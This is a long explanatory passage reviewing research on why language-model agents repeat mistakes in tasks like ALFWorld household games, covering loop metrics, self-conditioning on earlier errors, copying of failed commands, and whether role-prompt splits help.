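# Why a language-model agent repeats its errors, and whether splitting it into role prompts corrects them

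## Language-model agents, text household tasks and role prompts

A language-model agent is a program that carries out a task by repeatedly calling a large language model. At each call, the model reads the task and a record of the attempt so far, then writes one action. The program passes the action to an environment, such as a website, a code repository or a simulated kitchen, and adds the environment's response to the record before the next call. These agents can repeat the same error many times, such as mistaking a pot for a pan or retrying an action that has just failed. One remedy is to split the work among several calls with different instructions. In *InterAct*, Chen and Chang (2023) gave a household agent a checker to confirm objects and a sorter to rank places to search, and reported success on 98% of the test tasks. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the tasks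 are and how an agent without these helpers performs on them.

### The agent loop

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, gave the loop a compact notation. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$ and issues an action $a_t$. The choice follows a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, a probability distribution over actions given the context

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t).$$

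This context is the agent's history, which consists of its earlier actions, the replies to them, and any reasoning it wrote. An episode is one attempt at one task, from the first action to success or a step limit. The actor is the call that picks the next action, as distinct from any other calls added to check or advise.

In practice the history is a growing chat transcript. In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026), the actor has standing instructions to write a line of reasoning and then an action copied exactly from a list. Each turn adds a message with the newest observation and the available actions, and the model receives it along with all the earlier steps. An episode stops after 25 steps.

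The model's weights, the numbers set by training, do not change during an episode, so anything the agent learns along the way exists only as text in its history. Given a text, the weights determine a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The program then either takes the most probable token each time, which is called greedy decoding, or draws one at random according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how widely the random draws spread.

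If two instances of one model are given the same text, they assign each possible answer the same probability, so their answers can differ only because of random sampling. Getting a systematically different answer from the same weights requires changing the text.

### ReAct and example episodes

The usual baseline in this literature is a ReAct agent, which alternates written thoughts with actions. Formally, Yao and colleagues enlarge the set of actions $\mathcal{A}$ to $\mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the space of all language. An element of $\mathcal{L}$ is a thought, such as a list of places where a desk lamp is likely to stand, or a note that the first of two pillows is already on the sofa. A thought has no effect on the environment and returns no new observation. Whether right or wrong, it only joins the context, which the model receives as input on the next call.

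Yao and colleagues' main experiments used PaLM-540B, a Google model, without training it further. They showed it the format by placing worked examples at the top of the prompt, a method called few-shot prompting. For the household tasks, they picked three training tasks of each type and wrote out an episode for each by hand. They included thoughts in these episodes to break down the goal, track completed subgoals, choose the next one, and reason about where an object might be. Each prompt contained two of the three episodes, and using every pair in both orders gave six prompts per task type.

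The best of the six prompts solved 71% of the test tasks, the average was 57%, and the worst solved 48%. With the thoughts deleted from the examples, the best prompt solved 45%. Another variant limited the thoughts to the goal and the current subgoal, and its best prompt solved 53%, so the content of the thoughts mattered as well as their presence.

Success ranged from 48% to 71% across six runs that used the same model, tasks and format and differed only in the choice and order of two example episodes. A later system that adds a role prompt and rewrites its examples at the same time could therefore gain a good deal from the rewriting alone. Picking the best of the six runs on the same games that produce the score also inflates the result somewhat.

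### ALFWorld

The test tasks come from ALFWorld (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), a set of text games built as a counterpart to a visual household simulator. Each game puts the agent in a room where portable objects lie in or on furniture and appliances, which the benchmark calls receptacles. There are six types of task.

| Task type | What the agent must do | Unseen test tasks |
|---|---|---|
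| Pick & Place | Find an object and put it in a given place | 24 |
| Examine in Light | Find an object and look at it under a lamp | 18 |
| Clean & Place | Find an object, wash it, put it in a given place | 31 |
| Heat & Place | The same, with heating | 23 |
| Cool & Place | The same, with cooling | 21 |
| Pick Two & Place | Find two objects of one kind and put both in a given place | 17 |

The opening text names the receptacles but not what they hold. A sample game on the project page, *Aligning Text and Embodied Environments for Interactive Learning*, opens in a room with five shelves, three drawers, two side tables, a safe, a bed, a desk and a garbage can. To find an alarm clock there, the agent has to go to the receptacles and look, opening any that are closed. It has a small set of commands: go to a receptacle, open or close it, take an object from it, put an object in or on it, clean,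 heat or cool an object with an appliance, and switch something on. Every object has a number, so a typical command is "take pan 1 from stoveburner 1".

If a command works, the game confirms it in a sentence. If it fails, the game replies only "Nothing happens", whether the agent misspelled the command, stood in the wrong place, or asked for a pan where there is only a pot. Shridhar and colleagues wrote in 2020 that this reply gives no useful feedback and that a fully deterministic actor tends to repeat the failed action.

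The benchmark has 3,553 training tasks and two test sets. The 140 "seen" tasks take place in rooms from the training set, and the 134 "unseen" tasks take place in new rooms. Almost all published scores for language-model agents are from the unseen set, which is so small that a single task changes the overall score by 0.75 of a percentage point and the Pick Two & Place score by nearly 6 points. For an agent that solves about three quarters of the tasks, the 95% margin of error from task sampling alone is roughly 7 points either way.

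### How strong current agents are

The best current models now solve every task in the benchmark. In *Stop Going in Circles*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran seven models as plain ReAct agents, with two example episodes, temperature 0 and at most 100 steps. Five of them solved all 134 tasks. GPT-6 Astra needed 9.5 actions on average. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the weakest of the seven, needed 21.2 and solved 126 tasks.

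Below that level the scores vary, partly because the set-ups differ. Yu and colleagues' agents received a list of all valid commands at every step. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, tested mid-size open models that had to compose commands from general templates, wrote no thoughts and had only 40 steps. Those models solved about three quarters of the tasks. *SGG-ReflAct* (2026) and *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026) report ReAct scores for older and smaller models.

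| Model, with no helper calls | Success on the 134 unseen tasks | Source |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM-540B (best of six prompts) | 70.9% | Yao and colleagues |
| GPT-3, text-davinci-002 | 78.4% | Yao and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 80.6% | *SGG-ReflAct* |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.5% | *SGG-ReflAct* |
| Gemma-4-26B | 20.1% | *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 38.8% | *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* |
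| Qwen3.8-27B | 74.6% | Chen and Chen |
| Gemma-4-31B | 77.6% | Chen and Chen |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94.0% | Yu and colleagues |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 97.8% | Yu and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.5, GLM-5.3 | 100% | Yu and colleagues |

GPT-5.4-mini solved 23 of the 24 Pick & Place tasks and 16 of the 23 heating tasks, but none of the 31 cleaning tasks. A model that can find and heat a potato should be able to find and wash a mug, so the cleaning failures probably come from something in the set-up, perhaps the exact wording of one command, rather than the model's general ability. Scores from different papers are not on the same scale, so comparisons are most meaningful when one team ran both agents in the same harness.

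A perfect score is weaker evidence of an agent's ability than it seems, because a script with no language model can also achieve one. Chen and Chen (2026) wrote such a script for a second paper, *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*. The script visits receptacles in a fixed order, based on how often the training games put the target's kind of object in each kind of receptacle. At each stop it checks only whether the target is there, and once it has the target, it runs a fixed routine for the task type. It solved all 134 unseen tasks in an average of 9.7 steps.

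The list of valid commands alone supplies that fact. "Take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" appears on the list if and only if the bowl is in the cabinet, and a version of the script that read only the list also solved every unseen task. Trained agents also rely on the list. A 7-billion-parameter model that solved 91.8% of the tasks still solved 74.6% when Chen and Chen blanked out every observation but kept the list.

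When a burner holds only a pot, the list of options doesn't include "take pan 1 from stoveburner 1", so the interface prevents that mistake for an agent that reads the list. The agent in *InterAct* had no such list. The 100% scores of 2026 show that a single agent on a strong model doesn't need helpers to finish these tasks when it has the list and plenty of steps. Because the list prevents some mix-ups, the scores don't quite prove that current models have stopped confusing similar objects. The success rates of 2022 and 2023 describe the models of those years.

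### Role prompts, role splits and their neighbors

A role prompt is an instruction that gives one model call a narrow job. Chen and Chen print several in their paper on self-simulation, where an agent imagines the result of an action before choosing it. Under one prompt, the model simulates the household and predicts the exact observation that a candidate action would bring. Under another, it rates that candidate from 1 to 9. The same model does both jobs, and in full episodes it also proposes the candidates. All these calls receive the same task, opening observation and up to ten recent steps, so they differ mainly in their instructions and in the notes they pass along.

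A role split divides one agent's work among calls with different role prompts. If every role runs on the same weights, it is a same-model system. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) defines each agent in a workflow as a triple $n_i = (b_i, p_i, \tau_i)$ of a base model, a role prompt and a set of tools. It calls a workflow homogeneous if all the $b_i$ are equal, which is the same-model case, and heterogeneous otherwise.

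The paper then proves that one agent in a single conversation can reproduce a same-model workflow's distribution over transcripts, which follows almost directly from the definitions. Suppose the workflow calls role $i_t$ at step $t$. The reply comes from the distribution $b(\cdot \mid p_{i_t}, h_{t-1})$, where $p_{i_t}$ is the role prompt and $h_{t-1}$ is the history so far. If the single agent gives the model the same role prompt and history at that step, its reply comes from the same distribution. Because this holds at every step, the two procedures produce the same distribution over whole transcripts. The proof assumes that tools are deterministic, that the next role depends only on the visible history and tool outputs, and that decoding is greedy or shares its random draws.

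The several "agents" of a same-model system are therefore a way of arranging text. The arrangement can still matter, because a role split and a single agent are equivalent only while both give the model the same text. A checker run as an isolated call, without the actor's history, receives different text and may well answer differently, as may a checker that can look something up. If a role split outperforms a single agent on the same weights, the cause must be the text the calls receive or the number of calls.

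An ensemble puts the same question to a model many times and combines the answers, usually by vote, with no division of labor. Yao and colleagues used one as a baseline on HotpotQA, a set of questions that draw on several Wikipedia passages. They sampled 21 chains of reasoning at temperature 0.7 and kept the majority answer, which raised accuracy from 29.4% to 33.4%. Voting cancels errors that come from random sampling but not errors that most of the samples share, and a mistake that returns on every attempt is probably a shared one. An ensemble with the same number of calls is still a fair comparison for any role split, because it uses the extra computation without roles.

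Teams that combine different models are a separate case, because one model may be better than another at its role. Yu and colleagues deliberately built such a team, in which a small, fast decision model chooses the actions and a large language model takes over for a step or two when the small one gets stuck in a loop. The checker-and-sorter system of 2023 also combined different models, running its helpers on ChatGPT and its actor on the older text-davinci-002.

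## What counts as a repeated error, and how common it is

Chen and Chang wrote that they added their helpers because earlier agents that run on a single model keep making the same mistakes. They did not count those mistakes, and "the same mistake" can mean several things. A recurring error is the same kind of mistake made in different tasks, such as taking a pot for a pan in one kitchen after another. A loop is an action, or a short cycle of actions, that the agent repeats within an episode without making progress. An agent may also fail a task, restart it from the beginning, and fail in the same way.

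These problems can occur separately. An agent that confuses a pot with a pan once per episode has a recurring error but never loops, so a program that interrupts identical actions would not help. An agent that loops in one episode may do well when it starts the same task over.

### The pot-and-pan episode

Chen and Chang print a short excerpt from an episode in which a ReAct agent has to find a pan. The agent goes to the first stove burner, and the game's output lists a pot on it. The agent then writes the thought that it has found the pan and needs to take it next. It issues the command "take pan 1 from stoveburner 1", and the excerpt ends with the game's response, "Nothing happens".

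The mistake is in the thought, which misidentifies an object that was correctly identified in the game's text one step earlier. The failed command follows from that mistake. So far there is a misidentification and one wasted action, but no loop. A loop starts if the agent repeats the command, but if it goes to a cabinet instead, the misidentification has wasted a couple of steps.

One episode also can't show that the error recurs. Chen and Chang wrote that text-davinci-002, the model behind this agent, tends to treat similar objects as identical, but they did not report how many of the agent's failures began with this error.

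*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) sorts an agent's unfounded actions by whether they contradict the task instructions, the history or the current observation. Under this scheme, taking the pot for a pan contradicts the observation, while retrying the command contradicts the history, which by then contains the failure. The distinction matters for any remedy because a checker could catch the misidentification just by comparing the words "pot" and "pan", but no checker can recognize a loop without the history.

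### When going back is the right move

Returning to a drawer can be sensible search or part of a loop, and you can't tell which from the action alone. Chen and Chang describe an agent that had to put two pillows on a sofa, both of which were on an armchair. The agent carried one pillow to the sofa and then listed the places where the second might be, leaving out the armchair because it had already been there. At step 49, it wrote that it could not find the second pillow, although the pillow was still on the armchair and the observation that listed it there was still in the history. In a similar episode with a rewritten prompt, the agent went back to the armchair first and finished the task.

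Only the successful agent repeated itself. But Chen and Chang also report that ReAct agents often revisit places for no reason when looking for a second object, and sometimes issue identical actions that get identical replies. A simple count of revisited places would not distinguish useful returns from useless ones.

Returning to a place is useless if nothing relevant has changed since the agent's last visit, whether in the place's contents, what the agent is looking for, or what it knows. This is hard to check automatically, so researchers use approximations, and the rates they publish depend heavily on which approximation they choose.

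### Two ways to detect a loop

*TIDE* (2026), a set of diagnostic measures for agent transcripts, treats an episode as a path through the states of the environment. If $s$ stands for states and $a$ for actions, a cycle is a stretch of the path that ends in the state where it began:

$$l_{ij} = [s_i, a_i, \ldots, a_{j-1}, s_j], \qquad s_i = s_j,$$

with no shorter cycle inside it. An action that leaves the state unchanged is a cycle of length one.

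A cycle is not yet a loop, because the agent may have learned something on the way round and may do something new next. *TIDE* counts a loop only when a cycle repeats the one immediately before it, with the same states and the same actions. The loop ratio is the share of all actions that such repeats take up:

$$LR = \frac{\sum_{l_{ij} \in \mathcal{L}_{loop}} (j - i)}{\text{total actions}}.$$

Under this definition, the failed attempt to take the pan is a cycle, since the kitchen stays as it was. A second identical attempt is a loop of length one. An agent that makes the attempt five times in a 20-action episode has four loop actions and a loop ratio of 20%. The return to the armchair isn't a cycle, because one pillow has since moved to the sofa.

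*TIDE* compares states and actions in ALFWorld by exact text. It does not count a loop when an agent asks for "pan 2" after failing to take "pan 1", or when an agent searches the same ten drawers again in a different order. The loop ratio is therefore a conservative measure of wasted repetition.

A group of national AI safety institutes used a simpler rule. Their report, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), counted an attempt as repetitive if the agent called the same tool with exactly the same arguments for three or more consecutive turns. The agents ran on two open models, which the report calls E and F, and worked on computer-security puzzles whose solution is a hidden string of text. By this rule, 28.9% of model E's attempts and 12.4% of model F's were repetitive.

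This rule ignores the environment's replies. The report's own example is an agent that typed the command "HEAD NORTH" three times in a row. If the agent was in a maze, it may have moved forward each time, and *TIDE* would not count those moves because the state changed. The three-turn rule also misses an agent that keeps walking back and forth between the same two empty shelves, because its command changes every turn. *TIDE* would count this loop, since each round trip repeats the one before.

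Seah and colleagues also looked for repetition in the agents' written reasoning. They flagged an attempt if two consecutive passages of reasoning shared more than 75% of their combined wording, measured by Jaccard similarity. They flagged 3.6% of model F's attempts and 55.3% of model E's. Model E therefore repeated its reasoning about 15 times as often as model F, though it repeated its actions only a little over twice as often.

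### How often agents loop, and how often they get out

In ALFWorld, exact loops are rare. *TIDE* tested 17 models on the 140 seen tasks, and for 11 of them, less than 1% of actions were part of loops. The highest shares were 10.4% for Mistral-7B, a small older model, and 9.5% for gpt-oss-120b.

Many of the models that hardly ever looped still failed most tasks. Phi-4 had a loop ratio of 0.2% and solved 25% of the tasks, and GLM-4-32B had a ratio of zero and solved 38%. Their failures were mostly not due to repeating the same action word for word.

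The same model can loop far more in one environment than in another. Qwen3-4B had a loop ratio of 0.3% in ALFWorld but 32% in FrozenLake, a grid on which the agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole, and 37% in WebShop, a simulated online store. The larger DeepSeek and Gemini models stayed at or below 1% in all five text environments that *TIDE* used. Agents that operate a phone through its screen looped far more than these. On Android tasks, the loop ratio was 45% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which was built for operating phones, and 33% for Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger general model. A loop ratio therefore describes a model in a particular environment and can't be assumed to hold in another.

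*LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues, 2026) uses a much looser definition. In the game, a model has up to 30 clicks to get from one Wikipedia page to another by following links. The prompt lists the pages it has already visited and up to 50 links to choose from. A game contains a loop if the model visits any page more than once, so even one deliberate step back counts.

Gemini 3 Pro looped in 13% of the easy games, where the shortest route takes three or four clicks, and won 62% of those. It looped in 86% of the hard games, where the shortest route takes seven or eight clicks, and won 10% of those. Claude Opus 4.5 looped in 92% of the hard games. The paper gives the share of those that it won as 12% in one place and 1% in another, but only 12% is consistent with its overall win rate of 18% on hard games.

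Models that loop equally often can differ in how often they recover. On games of medium difficulty, Kimi K2 and Llama 3.3 70B both looped 73% of the time, but Kimi K2 won 29% of the games in which it looped and Llama won 17%. The number of visits to a page also helps distinguish sensible backtracking from getting stuck. On the hard games, GPT-5 Nano visited its most-visited page about seven times on average, which is hard to explain as sensible backtracking.

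In one game, Gemini 3 repeated an error and then recovered. On the page about the Parthenon, it chose the link to Athens at step 9 and again at step 15, with much the same argument. When it returned to the page at step 26, it wrote that it had been stuck in a loop around Athens, chose Ephesus instead, and reached the target. Noticing the repetition usually wasn't enough, though. In a sample of games that Ziomek and colleagues read closely, the models nearly always acknowledged in their reasoning that they were repeating themselves, but in many cases they kept alternating between the same pages until they ran out of clicks.

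Zhang and colleagues studied recovery by starting the model inside the loop. They saved real histories from web and software tasks, stopping just before a decision. In one group of cases, the history already contained repeated actions that the agent should have abandoned. Each model wrote a single next action, and another model, o4-mini, judged whether that action was faithful to the history.

The rate of clearly unfaithful actions ranged from 21% for DeepSeek's reasoning model to 59% for Llama-3.1-70B, with GPT-4o at 35%. The DeepSeek model could not process some of the longest cases. When the history instead contained an action that the environment had explicitly marked as an error, the rates ranged from 7% to 40%. The pan-seeking agent is in roughly this second situation after its first failed command, although "Nothing happens" is a vaguer signal than most error messages.

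Zhang and colleagues picked the cases for their flaws, so these figures measure the chance of a bad next step once the trouble has begun, not the share of episodes that contain a loop. The judge agreed with human labels on only about three quarters of a 160-case sample, so small differences between models mean little. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Failing the same task again

In the joint testing exercise, each agent attempted each task ten times. On one benchmark of 79 puzzles, model F both succeeded and failed on 45 tasks (57%), and model E did so on 39 (49%). On roughly half of the puzzles, then, a retry could succeed after a failure. The agents ran at a temperature of 0.7, so random sampling could lead to different steps on each attempt. At temperature 0, in a deterministic game like ALFWorld, a fresh attempt with the same prompt should repeat nearly the same steps, and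 a second failure would add almost no information.

An agent that fails a task ten times out of ten is not necessarily repeating an error. Both agents failed one puzzle on every attempt, but Seah and colleagues found that the agent could not download a file it needed. The file opened in a web browser, so the fault probably lay in the test machine's network. In another puzzle, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and this mistake alone caused four of the ten attempts to fail.

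The success counts also don't record why an attempt failed, so someone has to compare the transcripts to find out whether two attempts failed for the same reason. An agent that mistakes a pot for a pan on the first attempt and runs out of steps in the wrong room on the second has failed twice without repeating an error.

### Misread objects in recent models

The best recent evidence on errors that recur across tasks concerns agents that work from images. *InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 current models as assistants that look through a person's camera and tell the person what to do. A second model played the person in a simulated home or workplace. Claude Fable 5.1 did best, completing 42% of the 120 tasks.

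Wang and colleagues then found the first error in each failed task and sorted them into six types. Visual perception and memory errors together made up 70% to 86% of first errors, depending on the model. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, perception alone accounted for 70%. Kimi K3's first error was slightly more often one of memory (39%) than of perception (34%).

Misreading a scene is still a common way for a strong model to fail. It is a recurring error in the broad sense that the same type of mistake appears in many tasks, but the data don't show that a model confuses the same two objects every time. The pot-and-pan episode was a different problem, because the game supplied the word "pot" and the agent wrote "pan". An assistant with a camera has to identify the object from the pixels, so a checker that only compares words wouldn't help it.

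### Loops as a cause and loops as a behavior

In the Wikipedia game, loops look like the main cause of failure, since practically every game Gemini 3 Pro lost contained one. It looped in 13% of easy games and failed to recover in 38% of those, which is about 5% of all easy games and matches its 5% loss rate. On hard games, it looped in 86% and failed to recover in 90% of those, which is about 77% and again matches its loss rate.

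However, the format of the game makes this almost inevitable. A model loses only by using up its 30 clicks without reaching the target, so every lost game is 30 clicks long. The hard games that Gemini 3 won took about 12 on average. A model that wanders among related pages for 30 clicks will probably land on one of them twice, whatever caused it to wander.

Ziomek and colleagues also fitted a line to success rate against loop frequency for all their models and found a slope of −1.02. The slope would be exactly −1 if every game with a loop ended in defeat and every game without one ended in victory. Loop frequency on this definition is therefore nearly the same measure as the failure rate, so the correlation can't show that loops cause the losses.

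Task difficulty could plausibly cause both repetition and failure in other studies too. Seah and colleagues had a language model scan the puzzle transcripts, and it flagged repetitive actions much more often on the tasks that the agents usually failed. An agent may well repeat a bad action because it has found nothing better to try. In that case, stopping the repetition would save some computation but wouldn't solve the puzzle.

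Early papers on these agents treated loops in different ways. Yao and colleagues labeled failed ReAct episodes on HotpotQA by hand and attributed 47% of them to reasoning errors. That category included episodes in which the model kept repeating its earlier thoughts and actions, so they did not count loops separately. In *Reflexion*, Shinn and colleagues (2023) let an agent write a note about its failure and try again. In ALFWorld, they ended an attempt early if the same action had brought the same reply more than three times, or if the agent had taken more than 30 actions. They called the repetition a hallucination, and Chen and Chang use the word the same way. This label treats the loop itself as the reason for failure, even when the agent started looping because it misread an object.

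Suppose an agent mistakes a pot for a pan, issues the same failed command five times in a row, and then searches elsewhere without success until it reaches a limit of 30 actions. How this episode is recorded would depend on the scoring method.

| Scoring method | How the episode would count |
|---|---|
| Loop ratio, *TIDE* | 4 loop actions out of 30, or 13% |
| Three identical calls in a row, Seah and colleagues | One repetitive attempt |
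| Same action and reply more than three times, Shinn and colleagues | One hallucination |
| Hand-labeled cause, Yao and colleagues | One reasoning error |
| Type of first error, Wang and colleagues | One perception error, however many retries follow |

Counting repeated behavior is enough for a system that only needs to know when to step in, such as the one by Yu and colleagues that switches models when it detects a loop. Whether a checker would help depends on what causes the errors. A checker that compares names acts before the first failed command, so it can prevent at most the failures that begin with a misidentified object. Chen and Chang did not measure what share of failures begin that way.

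## Why the same model makes the same mistake again

A model can repeat a mistake for at least three reasons. Its weights may favor the wrong answer, so it tends to make the mistake whenever the same question comes up. Its context may already contain that mistake or similar ones, which makes the mistake more likely. Or the model may be missing a fact it needs, because the fact has dropped out of the context or lies so far back that the model no longer uses it.

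These causes correspond to different properties of the model's probabilities. Let $a^\times$ be the wrong action, $c$ the context the actor received, $q$ a short context with only the task and the relevant observation, and $f$ the fact in question.

| Cause | What holds for the model's probabilities |
|---|---|
| A wrong association in the weights | $\pi(a^\times \mid q)$ is already high |
| An effect of the history | $\pi(a^\times \mid c)$ is higher than $\pi(a^\times \mid q)$ |
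| A missing fact | $\pi(a^\times \mid c, f)$ is much lower than $\pi(a^\times \mid c)$ |

The causes can also combine. An agent may mistake a pot for a pan because of its weights, then retry the failed command because that command is now in its history. A new call without the history would help prevent the retry, but it might well confuse the pot and the pan again.

### Making the mistake again from a clean start

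If the model's weights make a mistake likely, the agent should repeat it even after the failed attempt is deleted from its history. Gumaan (2026) tested this in *Feedback That Backfires* with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, in a simulated office with tools for files, contacts, calendars and messages. The agent had 24 tasks, at most six steps for each, and greedy decoding. With an ordinary history, 31% of its failed calls were exact copies of a call that had already failed in the same episode. When the program deleted each failed call and its error message, the share rose to 80%.

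Deleting the attempt restores exactly the text that produced the call, so greedy decoding produces the same call again. Even with random sampling, a wrong call with a 90% probability would recur in about nine of ten fresh attempts.

"In the weights" is shorthand here for what the test shows, which is that the weights and the task text together produce the mistake without the earlier steps. An unclear tool description could cause this as easily as a false belief about the tool. Chen and Chang's explanation, that text-davinci-002 treats similar objects as identical, also doesn't depend on earlier steps, so if it is right, the model should confuse the objects again in a fresh context.

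### Earlier errors make later errors more likely

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied the effect of the history with a task so simple that a lack of knowledge or planning could not explain the failures. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn the model receives one word, $k_t$, and adds its number to a running total:

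$$S_t = S_{t-1} + D[k_t], \qquad S_0 = 0.$$

The model replies with only the new total. Each turn is scored only on whether the model correctly updated its own previous total, so one early mistake does not make every later turn wrong.

All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model in the first experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. Compounding explains part of this. If a model gets each turn right with probability $p$, it completes $t$ turns without a mistake with probability $p^t$, so with an accuracy of 95.5% per turn, only about half of runs would get through 15 turns without a mistake. But the accuracy per turn also fell as the runs went on, which compounding can't explain.

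Accuracy could fall over many turns because the text grows longer or because it contains errors. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, controlled what share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when the whole history was correct, accuracy was below its starting level, so length accounted for some of the drop. When they raised the share of wrong answers and kept the history the same length, accuracy fell further. This additional drop is self-conditioning, the rise in a model's error rate when its history contains its own earlier errors.

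The larger models Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, all without a thinking phase, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy also fell as the share of wrong answers in it grew. Larger models are therefore better at keeping track of the total over many turns but no less prone to self-conditioning. Self-conditioning probably occurs because models learn in training to continue a text in the most likely way, and the likely continuation of a text full of wrong sums is another wrong sum.

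The team also tried three remedies:

- **Self-verification.** A prompt told the model to check its previous total at every turn and recalculate if necessary. Gemma 3 models that reasoned step by step did better at first, but the checks filled up their context window, and accuracy then collapsed sooner. Qwen3 models with thinking enabled barely improved, and they sometimes made arithmetic errors in the check itself.
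- **A shorter history.** Gemma3-12B kept going for longer when it saw only its most recent turns. This works because the new total depends only on the previous total, the new word and the dictionary. A household agent also has to remember which drawers it has searched.
- **Majority voting.** Several samples at each turn, with roughly as many tokens in total as step-by-step reasoning would use, improved Gemma3-12B only slightly. All the samples in a vote followed the same history, which probably limited what the vote could correct.

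It is uncertain how much of this carries over to household tasks. Sinha and colleagues read another team's annotations of failed agent runs, looking for cases in which an agent kept repeating earlier mistakes until it failed. They estimated that about 48% of the ALFWorld failures resembled self-conditioning, compared with 33% in WebShop and 20% in GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants. These estimates rely on judgments about descriptions of failures. Unlike in the running-sum experiment, nobody altered the histories to test whether the agents would otherwise have succeeded. An agent can also repeat a mistake because its weights make that mistake likely, so the 48% is best read as a rough upper estimate.

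### Thinking models and worked-out mistakes

Thinking models write a long stretch of reasoning before they answer. They are usually trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results. In the running-sum task, Qwen3 models with thinking enabled showed no self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may weaken the model's habit of simply continuing the text, and the program removes the reasoning of earlier turns from the history, so the model approaches each turn afresh. They also found that the reasoning did not refer back to the model's earlier answers. Prompting alone did not have the same effect. Gemma 3 models prompted to reason step by step still did worse when their history contained errors. When the history contained no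 reasoning from earlier turns, these models even stopped reasoning despite an instruction to reason, because they were following the format of their earlier replies as well as the content.

Thinking does not protect a model from every kind of error in its context. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (*Contextual Drag*, 2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles, alone or with one or two wrong solutions. They told the models to check each solution before writing their own. On hard problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, one wrong solution reduced GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 52% to 18% and Qwen3-32B's from 65% to 41%. The strongest models lost much less. GPT-5 fell from 88% to 82% on the 2025 problems, and Gemini 3 Pro's score on the 2024 problems did not change.

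Qwen3 models thus resisted wrong answers in one study and followed them in the other, possibly because the contexts contained different material. The running-sum history held only numbers, which a model can ignore if it recalculates the total from the words. Cheng and colleagues supplied whole solutions, which contain reasoning that a model can continue from partway through. In the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, they found that the models' new expressions were closer in structure to the wrong solution than expressions written without it.

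The effect persisted when the model was told that the solution was wrong, and for some models it persisted even when they worked this out themselves. When GPT-OSS-20B correctly judged the solution to be wrong, its own answers were still much worse than without the solution, while the Nemotron models largely recovered. A ReAct agent's history is somewhere between the two experiments because it includes the agent's old thoughts. For example, "I have found the pan" is a short piece of reasoning that stays in the text after the command based on it fails.

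Cheng and colleagues also compared two ways of using extra attempts with GPT-OSS-20B. Accuracy gradually declined when each new attempt included the previous one in its context, but rose steadily when the model made the attempts independently and the majority answer was taken. Voting may have helped so little in the running-sum task because its samples were not independent in this sense.

### Copying a command that has just failed

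An agent's history usually contains the failed command word for word, followed by an error message. The message is supposed to make the command less likely. Gumaan tested whether it does by comparing the probability of the command before and after the failure enters the text. If $C$ is the context before the attempt and $o^\times$ is the error message, the corrective gain is

$$G = \log \pi(a^\times \mid C) - \log \pi\big(a^\times \mid C \oplus (a^\times, o^\times)\big),$$

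where $\oplus$ means adding the command and the reply to the history. A positive $G$ means that the record of the failure made the command less likely, as intended.

$G$ was negative for all six models tested, which came from the Llama, Qwen and SmolLM families and had between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. On average, each token of the failed call became about 2.8 times as likely after the failure. Among four candidate calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 6% to 54%. Greedy decoding never produced the failed call before the failure, but did so in 19% of cases afterward. The effect per token was about the same size when three of the models repaired short Python programs with real interpreter error messages.

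A failed command adds both its own text and an error message to the model's context. To separate their effects, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral reply, "Call recorded." The model was still nearly as likely to repeat the command as it was with the error message. By this measure, copying accounts for 83% of the increase in the command's likelihood. The correct call also became more likely, because it shares most of its words with the failed one, but its increase was much smaller.

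Other variations fit the copying explanation:

- A longer error message that hinted at the right argument made no measurable difference.
- A message that quoted the failed call made a repeat more likely.
- A second failure of the same call made a repeat more likely still.
- An instruction not to repeat failed calls left the probability about where it was.
- A short description of the failure, without the call itself, removed 76% of the effect.

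A model probably repeats its mistakes through the same mechanism that lets it learn from examples in a prompt. Researchers have found components called induction heads, which find an earlier place in the text that matches the current one and copy what came next. After "take pan 1 from", an induction head would raise the probability of whatever followed those words last time. Schmied and colleagues, whose work Gumaan cites, describe a related tendency called frequency bias, where a model tends to choose the action that occurs most often in its context. They observed it in simple gambling tasks and tic-tac-toe, and found that training reduced it but didn't remove it.

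In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) found signs of the same copying in somewhat larger models. When writing a reply, the models attended unusually strongly to the tokens at the same position in their earlier replies. As the history grew, their attention to those replies increased, while their attention to the environment's messages stayed about the same. This is what one would expect if the models used their old replies as a template, though attention patterns don't prove what causes an action.

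### Likely and unlikely mistakes

Gumaan created the failed calls in the tool experiment by altering correct ones, for example by dropping an argument, so that every model would get the same test. These calls differ from an agent's real mistakes because the model usually would not have written them itself.

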